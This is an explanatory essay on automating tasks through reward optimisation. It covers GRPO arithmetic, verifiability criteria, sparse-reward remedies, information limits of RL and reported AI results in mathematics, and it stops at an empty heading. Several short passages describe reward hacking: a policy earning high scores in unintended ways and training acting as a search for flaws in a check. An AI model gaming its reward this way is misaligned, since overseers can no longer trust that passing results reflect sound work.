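# The limits of automation by reward optimisation: which tasks it can reach and which it cannot

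## What does it mean to automate a task by optimising a reward?

In reward optimisation, a computer system attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned higher rewards. When the shift happens through training, which changes the system itself so that the improvement lasts, the method is called reinforcement learning (RL). RL has long been used in games and robotics, but its present importance dates from o1, a language model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Barber and Denain, writing in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, report that RL has since become central to how the leading AI companies train their models. They gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that sell training tasks to those laboratories.

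Optimising a reward is attractive because nobody has to write down how to do the task, as long as someone can tell how well an attempt went. The size of this advantage depends on what older methods require. The oldest method is to write the rules.

### Rules, examples and scores

The Jacquard loom of 1801 wove patterns from instructions punched onto cards. As with an ordinary computer program, a person had to state in advance what the machine should do in every case. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task "routine" if machines could do it by following explicit programmed rules. They predicted that computers would replace people in routine tasks and make them more productive in the rest. American data from 1960 to 1998 fit their predictions reasonably well. From the 1970s, workers did less routine work, both clerical and manual,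 and more problem-solving and communication. The shift was strongest in the industries that computerised fastest.

Programmers cannot automate a task with explicit rules if nobody can state the rules. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "We can know more than we can tell", and Autor and colleagues used the remark to describe the limit of what computers could then do. Their examples were driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque, which most adults could do but nobody could set out in code. A table in their paper also lists medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling and managing other people as nonroutine tasks. Engineers could sometimes avoid the problem by controlling the machine's surroundings so that it met only cases the rules covered, but they could not do this on a city street. In a footnote, the three economists mentioned neural networks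 as software still under development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

Neural networks made a second method, imitation, practical. Engineers collect recorded cases of the task together with what a competent person did, and adjust the network until its output matches the record. With enough labelled cheques, nobody needs to state what makes a scrawled 7 a 7. Developers of language models call this method supervised fine-tuning. They show the model questions with good answers and train it to reproduce the answers. The results depend on the supply and quality of examples. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, an account of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, also argue that human examples cap how well an imitator can perform, and that written solutions often omit the steps in which the solver reflected and checked. These omissions are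 another example of Polanyi's point that experts know more than they can tell.

Training a system with a reward requires neither rules for doing the task nor examples of it being done. Suppose a code repository has a bug and a set of tests that currently fail. An engineer can turn this into a training task without knowing how to fix the bug or how good programmers find bugs in general. The tests check only the result, so the system may arrive at a procedure that no one has described or demonstrated. Polanyi's gap between knowing and telling is then no longer an obstacle, provided that people can recognise a good result and score it more easily than they can explain how to produce it.

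Whichever method applies, it automates a task, and a job contains many tasks. Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise*, compare two American occupations that both lost routine tasks to software between 1980 and 2018. Employment of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real wage rose from about $13 to $18 an hour. Employment of stock and inventory clerks rose from roughly 540,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell slightly. They argue that software took over the simpler parts of the accounting clerks' work and the more expert parts of the inventory clerks' work. Showing that a machine can do a task is therefore not enough to show what will happen to the people who do it now.

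### The training loop

RL for language models starts with a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In RL terms, the network is the policy, the rule the system uses to choose its next action. Training then repeats one cycle many times.

Each training cycle starts with a task, such as a contest problem or a repository with a bug. The policy works on the task inside an environment. For mathematics this may be just space to write in, while for office work it may be a replica of a spreadsheet program or a website. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, which differ because it picks tokens partly at random. A verifier, meaning whatever checks the attempts, returns a reward for each one. An optimisation algorithm then changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to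 make the token choices in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable. The next cycle starts with the updated policy.

In one such run at DeepSeek, Guo and colleagues trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Although they skipped supervised fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Newer models have long since passed that score, but the training loop has kept the same structure.

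The network could already solve 15.6% of the problems at the start because pretraining on a great deal of mathematics and code had enabled it to produce plausible solutions, some of them correct. A network with random weights would have produced noise, leaving the verifier nothing to reward. The network first learns to produce candidate solutions by imitating human text, and the reward then selects among them.

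#### A worked example

A reward of 1 carries little information until there is something to compare it with. On an easy problem it is what anyone would expect, and on a hard one it is news. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its comparison from a second network, usually about as large as the policy, that estimates how much reward to expect. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a cheaper method that drops the second network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. They named it Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each attempt receives an "advantage":

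advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, which is 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong attempt (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The update pushes hard towards the two successes and gently away from the six failures, and the two pushes balance. Other results for a group of eight look like this:

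| Correct attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

(Some programs compute the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which turns +1.73 into +1.62. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, along with the size of the group, among the things that affect the estimate.)

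In the top and bottom rows, where all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the policy's update. The training program in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) sets such groups aside and waits until it has a full batch of attempts with nonzero advantages. Hard problems produce many such groups. A policy that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about 85% of groups, and even with 64 attempts per group it will fail them all in 27%. People who build training tasks therefore want at least an occasional success. Several of those whom Barber and Denain interviewed put the minimum at a pass rate of 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

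Dividing by the standard deviation, rather than only subtracting the mean, gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this bias among the method's trade-offs. In the basic version, every token in an attempt also receives the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains a mistake, training reinforces the mistake along with everything else. Only averaging over very many attempts separates the useful steps from the rest.

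The algorithm limits how much the policy changes, because the advantages come from a small, noisy sample and large changes could erase abilities the policy already has. It takes the ratio of an attempt's new probability to its old one, and clips it so that moving beyond a set range in one update brings no further benefit. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself.

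### Where the reward comes from

How the verifier arrived at its number doesn't affect this arithmetic, but it almost entirely determines the worth of the result.

The most dependable rewards come from automatic checks of correctness, called verifiable rewards. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues had the model put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a set format so that a program could compare it with the known answer, and they ran its code against test cases. They gave a second reward, weighted equally, for laying out the reasoning in the required form. A program can also check some office work, for example by comparing a pivot table with a reference table or a growth rate with the correct figure. These checks usually cover only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning.

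A letter of condolence has no answer key, but people can say which of two letters they prefer. RL from human feedback turns such choices into a reward. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate network, called a reward model, to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. The reward model then scores the policy's attempts, because raters could not read millions of them. This method predates the current wave of training on mathematics and code, and it did much to make chatbots pleasant to use. However, the policy optimises a prediction of what raters would say, which may differ from what they would actually say, and the letter they prefer may not be the one that would comfort its recipient most.

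A language model can replace human graders. It can score each attempt directly against a rubric, a list of criteria, or it can produce the preferences from which developers train a reward model. DeepSeek used model-generated preferences for the finished DeepSeek-R1. Guo and colleagues showed an earlier DeepSeek model pairs of answers, asked it four times which was better with the order shuffled, averaged the judgments, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. They say the aim was to capture human preferences, although the preferences came from a machine. They used the resulting reward in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final RL stage, because they found that longer training against it could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores in ways the designers did not intend.

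### Training a policy and searching for one answer

So far the aim has been a policy that will do well on cases it has not seen. A company that trains a model to reconcile bank statements already knows the correct reconciliations for the training statements, and wants the model to reconcile next month's. The reward shapes the model's behaviour on the training cases, and the company relies on generalisation, which means that the skill carries over to different cases.

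Some problems need solving only once. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of unit size. A program can check whether a proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon, and a better arrangement is valuable even if the system that found it can do nothing else. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, Google's system for such problems, as a very clever form of guess-and-check. Ordinary machine learning treats it as a failure, called overfitting, when a system does well only on the problem it practised. That is acceptable here because the system practises on the very problem it is meant to solve and doesn't need to generalise to others.

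Training a policy and searching for a solution to a single problem require different kinds of verifier. In *rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes problems that can themselves be checked, such as a coding task that comes with tests, from collections of related problems that can be checked only with privileged information, such as past contest questions with their answers. An answer key is enough to train a policy, because it has to cover only the training questions. Nobody has the answer to an open problem, so a search needs a way to check candidate solutions to that specific problem without it. But a search avoids the risk, present in every trained policy, that new cases will differ from the training cases in a way the rewards didn't cover.

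The two uses often combine. When a new repository has tests, a model trained on many others can make several attempts and keep one that passes. If the repository has no tests, the model must rely on its training alone.

### What can be specified and what can be verified

In *Verifiability*, the researcher Andrej Karpathy contrasts two kinds of software. In Software 1.0, programmers write out the procedure by hand. He argues that someone forecasting the effect of computers on jobs in the 1980s should therefore have looked at whether a task could be specified, as typing, bookkeeping and calculation by hand could. In Software 2.0, people write down an objective, and a training algorithm searches for a neural network that does well on it. Forecasters should now look at whether a task can be verified, he argues, because a system can practise a verifiable task, given conditions such as attempts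 that are easy to repeat. Progress on other tasks has to come from skills that carry over from elsewhere or from imitation, which he considers a weaker method. He thinks this explains why AI has advanced unevenly, quickly in mathematics and code but more slowly in creative and strategic work and in tasks that combine knowledge of the world with context and common sense.

The contrast describes well where progress has been fastest. It is less clear how much it reveals about the final limits of automation, and Karpathy himself seems not to regard it as a permanent boundary. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* summarises a 2026 talk in which Karpathy said that everything can eventually be automated and that verifiability mainly determines which tasks come first.

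A program specifies a procedure, while a score specifies a result, and people may be no better at explaining what makes a result good than at explaining how they reached it. An experienced editor can tell that a chapter works and be unable to say why. In such cases Polanyi's gap applies to the standard instead of the method, and preference ratings and AI graders are attempts to bridge it. Karpathy's examples of verifiable tasks include the amount of time spent watching videos, alongside mathematics and code. A computer can count those minutes perfectly, but the count doesn't show whether the viewers were glad to have spent them. Almost any activity produces some number that a machine could increase. The question is which tasks have a score that can practically be used millions of times and still represents the work people wanted done.

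## What properties put a task within reach?

Wei and Karpathy each drew up a short list of what such a score requires. Wei names five properties: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Karpathy names three conditions, which concern the environment as much as the check. It has to be resettable, so that the system can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Allowing for overlap, the lists come to six properties:

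1. People agree on what a good result is. Where they disagree, similar attempts earn opposite rewards and the updates partly cancel.
2. The check is automatic and quick. The policy cannot change until rewards arrive, so a slow check limits how many updates fit into a training run.
3. Attempts and checks are cheap enough to run in great numbers. If an expert had spent ten minutes on each of the 5.3 million attempts in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run, the checking alone would have taken nearly 500 working years.
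4. The check is accurate. A check that passes wrong answers, as faulty test suites do, trains the policy to give them.
5. The reward is graded. Under pass-or-fail scoring, an attempt that nearly worked earns the same zero as nonsense.
6. The environment can return to the same starting point. GRPO compares several attempts at one task, and the comparison means little if the task changed in between.

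Wei's underlying reason is that a neural network learns most when it can take many update steps with plenty of signal in each. He concedes that most benchmarks lack a graded reward, and suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems. The average ranks policies, but it doesn't help with a single hard question on which every attempt scores zero.

That case suggests that the system must already succeed occasionally, a seventh condition that neither list includes. The table applies all seven conditions to four tasks. The entries are rough judgements, and better preparation could change some of them.

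| | Speeding up a sorting routine | Settling an insurance claim | Writing a novel | Setting a five-year company strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standard | Yes: correct order, less time | Mostly, from the contract, with disputes at the edges | No | Partly: owners weigh profit, growth and risk differently |
| Quick automatic check | Yes | Yes for old claims with a recorded decision; slow for new ones | No: a reader needs hours | No: about five years |
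| Many attempts | Yes | Yes, on old files | Yes to write, no to read | Only in simulation |
| Accurate check | Yes, apart from small variations in timing | Limited by mistakes in the old decisions | No | No: luck and rivals affect the result |
| Graded reward | Yes: running time | Yes: the error in the payment | Rough rankings | Yes: profit |
| Same starting point | Yes | Yes for the file, but nobody can put new questions to the claimant | Yes | No |
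| Occasional success | Yes: start from a routine that works | Likely on simple claims | Depends on whose standard | Hard to know |

The sorting routine does well partly because it is small. Five different numbers can arrive in only 120 orders, so a program can test every one. The insurance claim looks nearly as good, but its reward measures agreement with the insurer's past decisions, so the trained model will learn to underpay if the company used to do so.

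Karpathy lists creative and strategic work among the lagging areas, and the table suggests a different reason for each. A model can draft many novels, but nobody has a fast and trustworthy way to score them. A company's accounts do provide a score, but the company can't repeat the same five years. A simulated market would allow repetition, but the value of the training would depend on how well the simulation matched the real market. One bad entry in a column can be enough to rule a task out, so counting the favourable entries would mislead. Researchers have used similar criteria to build an index of occupations.

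### Solving and checking

Several of these properties depend on checking being easier than solving, which Wei calls the asymmetry of verification. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, while checking a finished grid means looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Adding two 900-digit numbers is almost as easy as checking the sum, because the obvious way to check it is to do the addition again. For other tasks, checking is harder. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this diet benefits the general population would take years. Fact-checking an essay can also take longer than writing it.

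Preparation can make a task easier to check than to solve. Kim points out that checking the answer to a contest problem is almost as hard as solving it, because the final expression doesn't show how anyone reached it. But once someone has solved the problem and written down the answer, every later check is trivial. A good test suite likewise makes it easy to check code that would be tedious to read. One person's work beforehand can serve millions of attempts. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. Wei notes that for the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would settle many answers, but obscure ones would still have to be looked up.

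For programming tasks that come without tests, Kim describes having a model write tests from the instructions and then search for code that passes them. This takes less work, but if the model misreads the instructions, the same mistake can enter both the tests and the code.

Some open problems have solutions that are easy to check even though nobody knows them in advance. The Jacobian conjecture is that a map built from polynomials has a polynomial inverse whenever a certain determinant is a nonzero constant. A single counterexample would refute it. The conjecture had stood for decades when, in July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample he had found with the help of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the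 Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. Several independent mathematicians have also verified it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

Checking is easier than solving in examples like these, but they do not show that it is easier in general, and neither does P versus NP, which many people cite as support. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, which would mean that some problems are easy to check and hard to solve. But everything in NP is easy to check by definition, so this belief has no bearing on problems outside NP.

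Checking a solution can be harder than producing one. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will stop. The newsletter Computer Things explains Rice's theorem, a more general result that rules out a perfect bug finder for all programs.

Defenders of the asymmetry reply that nobody needs to judge arbitrary programs. A manager who asks for a program that stops can reject anything too tangled to follow, or demand a proof along with the code. On this view, checking is hard when someone is trying to fool the checker or when a claim has to hold for all possible inputs. Software security involves both. A particular vulnerability is usually easy to demonstrate once someone has pointed it out, but showing that a program has none means ruling out every attack, including those nobody has thought of.

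The reply seems right for ordinary delegation, where a checker can be fussy, but a check that is good enough for a colleague's work may not be good enough for reward optimisation. Training makes whatever passes the check more frequent, whether or not the work is sound. Over millions of attempts, this comes close to an adversarial search for flaws in the check, even though nobody intends to deceive.

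### The system must sometimes succeed

When every attempt in a group fails, the group contributes nothing to training, and on very hard tasks this happens in nearly all groups. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about 0.8% of groups of eight contain a success (1 − 0.999⁸), and about 6% of groups of 64 do.

*Learning on the Job* (2025) derives from the GRPO formula that a pass-or-fail question gives the largest updates when the policy gets it right half the time. Much practical training falls well short of that rate. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), a model with about one billion parameters earned zero on 83% of its attempts at simple Python problems during training. That figure slightly overstates the difficulty, because a group of attempts is wasted only if all of them fail. If all the problems had been equally hard, only about 23% of groups of eight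 would have contained no success. But failures cluster on the hard problems, so the true share would be higher. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems with no correct attempt and poorer performance. Weak models fail more problems for many reasons, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the missing signal held them back.

When a model rarely earns the full reward, one remedy is partial credit. In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026), a model answered open-ended questions in groups of four and had to match the reference answer exactly. It almost never did, and the only reward it earned was for correct formatting. Scoring answers by their word overlap with the reference instead gave a usable signal within five steps. This scoring is less accurate, because an answer with "not" in the wrong place can share nearly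 every word with the right one.

Another remedy is to start the policy partway through the task. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports that replaying the opening of an attempt raised useful groups per step from 25.9 to 36.7 for a 14-billion-parameter model on software tasks.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, went further by using a stronger model when every attempt in a group failed. The stronger model chose a point in one of the attempts and wrote three short alternative continuations from there. The policy then tried to finish the task three times from the end of each continuation. If a continuation led to at least one success, the policy learned to imitate it, with more weight on those that succeeded more often. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, plain RL raised one small model's score from 11.2% to 15.9%, and the new method raised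 it to 25.7%. Of the tasks the model had failed at the start, it learned to solve 8.1% with plain RL and 18.9% with the new method.

A failed attempt may thus have needed only a few better decisions to succeed. But the method discards a group of continuations if none of them succeeds, so it needs a helper that can get past the obstacle. For a company training the strongest model, that helper would have to be a person, or the same model with more time or information.

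### Late rewards and long tasks

A strategy succeeds or fails after thousands of decisions. This delay slows training because the policy can't learn from an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Running attempts in parallel makes up for some of the delay, so a thousand simulated month-long projects would still produce a thousand results a month. But parallel runs don't show which decisions deserved the reward, a problem RL researchers call credit assignment.

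*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, describes how assigning credit to individual actions gets harder as tasks get longer. An attempt at a mathematics problem runs from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools over many turns, may take over 100 turns and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Because basic GRPO gives a whole attempt one advantage, it can penalise dozens of sensible actions as much as the wrong tool call that came before them on the third turn. Longer attempts need more averaging to distinguish the mistake from the sensible actions, and each attempt takes more compute to produce.

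Researchers have tried to do better by training models to score intermediate steps, or by returning to a point in the middle, trying different actions and comparing the outcomes. Zhang shows that the second approach needs an exact return to the earlier state, including whatever the written record omits. For example, a sales agent might raise its price whenever a buyer looks keen, and close every deal. If the transcripts don't record how the buyer looked, they are equally consistent with raising the price helping or hurting, and collecting more of them won't settle which is true. Resetting therefore matters in the middle of a task as well as at the beginning, and it is possible with a code repository, which an engineer can restore from a snapshot at any moment, but not with a client's mood.

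### How much information a reward carries

Long attempts also yield little information for the computing they use. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared RL with pretraining, where the model is given the correct next token after each prediction. He estimated that each token provides at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits for most of training, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for a whole attempt, or less than 0.0001 bits per token when attempts run to more than 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guessed that each attempt would use a million tokens, so RL would provide roughly a millionth of the information that pretraining does for the same computing.

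Even one bit is a ceiling. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the expected information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit at a 50% success rate, 0.14 bits at 2%, and 0.011 bits at one in 1,000. It falls in the same way when success becomes nearly certain. Ord notes that this could make it expensive to train a competent system up to the 99% reliability that many uses require.

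Ord notes that his figures limit what a model could learn and don't measure what it does learn, and that scoring partial success could raise the limit. He adds that bits differ in value, since knowing whether the task succeeded is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's hasty comment. To explain why RL was still working so well, he guesses that it gives depth on the trained tasks without the breadth that pretraining gave. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts by agreeing with this style of reasoning, but then finds RL's continued success hard to reconcile with it.

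Part of the answer may be that RL needs to add very little. Most of the ability is already in the pretrained network, and a small change can bring it out. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compared ordinary training with a method that trains only a small set of added weights. The two performed equally well for RL even when the added set was very small, as the company had expected from the information argument. The argument can therefore be correct about how much information RL adds and still be a poor guide to how useful the training is.

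Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every attempt from RL runs of 1,000 steps. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the attempts from the last step alone, right and wrong together, without any rewards. On three benchmarks, a model with 1.7 billion parameters came within one percentage point of the full run's result, using 0.1% of the attempts. A smaller model needed the last 50 steps to get that close. They conclude that much of RL's computing goes into discovering better behaviour, and that learning the behaviour from samples takes comparatively little. All the models were small, so the proportions may differ for large ones. If the finding holds for large models too, sparse rewards are an obstacle mainly for the first system to acquire a skill, since later ones can imitate its attempts.

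Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL training needs 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from using 100 times more when a model answers questions. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) traces the figure to two charts that OpenAI published for o1. In one, 100 times more computing per answer raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more computing in RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%. That is roughly half the gain, so matching the first chart would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times more computing. Epoch AI objects that the charts have few points and no numbers on the computing axis, and that RL methods have probably improved considerably since. In one comparison, a newer method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in computing, though at a much smaller scale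 than o1.

The information argument also does not by itself predict poor returns. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much computing as pretraining for the same progress, a tenfold increase in computing would still bring as much improvement as it does in pretraining. Returns worsen only if that ratio grows, for example because attempts keep getting longer. Both of Ord's estimates concern how much computing RL needs, and neither identifies a task that RL could never learn.

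### Testing verifier's law

Wei's "verifier's law" begins with the claim that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This roughly fits the record in mathematics and code. Wei cites as evidence that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, nearly all of which are easy to verify. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include hardly any tasks that are hard to check, so results on them can't show that such tasks are harder to train AI on.

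"Proportional" is too strong, as factoring shows. When a number several hundred digits long is the product of two large primes, anyone can check proposed factors instantly and without error by multiplying them, but much of modern cryptography relies on nobody being able to find them. A wrong guess gives no useful indication of how close it was. Training on small numbers would supply some successes, but no known method for ordinary computers extends efficiently to large ones. Factoring has almost every other property on the list, but the lack of a graded reward and occasional success is enough to put it out of reach.

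The second sentence of the law predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. This is almost impossible to refute without a deadline, because a defender can say of any unsolved task that AI will solve it later or that it was never possible. Wei also offers a bolder version, in which AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within the next few years. Factoring doesn't refute that version, because it lacks the fifth property. The deadline makes the claim easier to test, but a defender can still explain any failure by saying the problem isn't solvable, until somebody else solves it.

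A fair test would be to list in advance open problems with all five properties, record serious attempts by AI systems to solve them, and count the problems that people or conventional software solved first. Each of these problems would have been solvable, easy to check, and beyond the AI systems that had tried it. Successes reported only after the fact, like the Jacobian counterexample, are weaker evidence because failed attempts are rarely reported.

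## Where has reward optimisation matched or passed human experts?

Reward optimisation first beat human experts at games. In 1992 TD-Gammon, IBM's backgammon program, learned by playing against itself and came close to the best human players. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo first learned by imitating human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from self-play and beat that version 100–0. In 2019 an OpenAI system defeated the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2. Games suit the method well because the rules determine who won, new matches require only computing power, and winning is the only aim. Outside games, mathematics comes closest to these conditions.

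### Exact checks

In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and an account of its training. This was the first open demonstration that rewards for checkable answers could produce strong mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the AIME, well above the average for human entrants, and 86.7% when Guo and colleagues took the most common answer from several attempts. The finished model did better than 96.3% of competitors on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. In both cases the developers had rewarded the model directly for correct answers to similar problems. But the models had passed good amateurs, not the best experts. AIME entrants are school pupils, and the finished model's Codeforces rating of 2029 was far below the ratings above 3,000 that the best competitors hold.

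Proofs are harder to score than final answers. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao doubted that anyone could train AI on olympiad proofs, saying, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." Within weeks an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the model worked under contest time limits without tools, and that three former olympiad winners graded its proofs independently. OpenAI ran the test itself and gave few details of the method. It credited general advances in RL and more computing per problem, and said it had not trained the model specifically for the olympiad.

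FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, uses problems with definite answers that a program can check, so nobody has to grade proofs. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models.

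The first score is from the original 50 problems and the second is from a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Those corrections can explain only part of the rise, because even if Tier 4 had contained errors at the same rate, and every error had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the 2025 score would still have been below 50%. No single human score corresponds to 97.6%, because each problem's author could presumably solve it, but few mathematicians could solve one far outside their own field. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, and that this became public only after an OpenAI model had set a record on it.

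### Open problems in mathematics

Problems with no published solution offer a different human baseline, but someone has to check each proof. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had already solved them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

A proof checker removes much of this difficulty. Lean, the most used, is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can confirm every step. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

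In August 2026 OpenAI presented ten results on long-standing problems, including new bounds on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, people and the model prepared the manuscripts together, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in tokens. The programmer Willison (2026) took the figure to mean $2,000 per problem. He also noted that OpenAI hadn't revealed how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving them.

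A month later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a much larger result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and whether smooth three-dimensional flow can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The paper presents a proof that it can, with a Lean version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes 10,000 AI agents working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

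The agents' share of the credit is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this, according to ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). Lean can't settle the dispute because it checks whether a proof is valid, not where its ideas came from.

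#### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI then used the same model to produce results in bulk, and on 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts in 372 families. A family may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and used one fixed procedure for most of the results. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model at least partly solved about 9% of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The company did not describe the rewards it had used to train the model.

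About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Readers of these results can largely stop worrying about hidden mistakes and ask whether the formal statement matches the claim and whether the result is new or important. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven struck him as notable, and only one had a Lean proof.

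The remaining 58% depend on human readers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Specialists could not have read all 722 manuscripts in a day, so the small number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the rest are correct. Some of the papers are also hard to read. According to the ACS article, a senior colleague of its author found one, on a favourite problem of his, so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor.

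Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), he also calls on OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Unlike a success rate, that list would show which kinds of problem the model can't solve. It would also help with the human baseline, because "open" problems include both famous questions that generations of mathematicians failed to answer and narrow ones that hardly anyone had tried. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them.

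The formally checked results are still strong evidence that AI can produce proofs that professional mathematicians had not found. They are weaker evidence about RL in particular, because the model also relied on pretraining and a lot of computing per problem, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

### Measured performance

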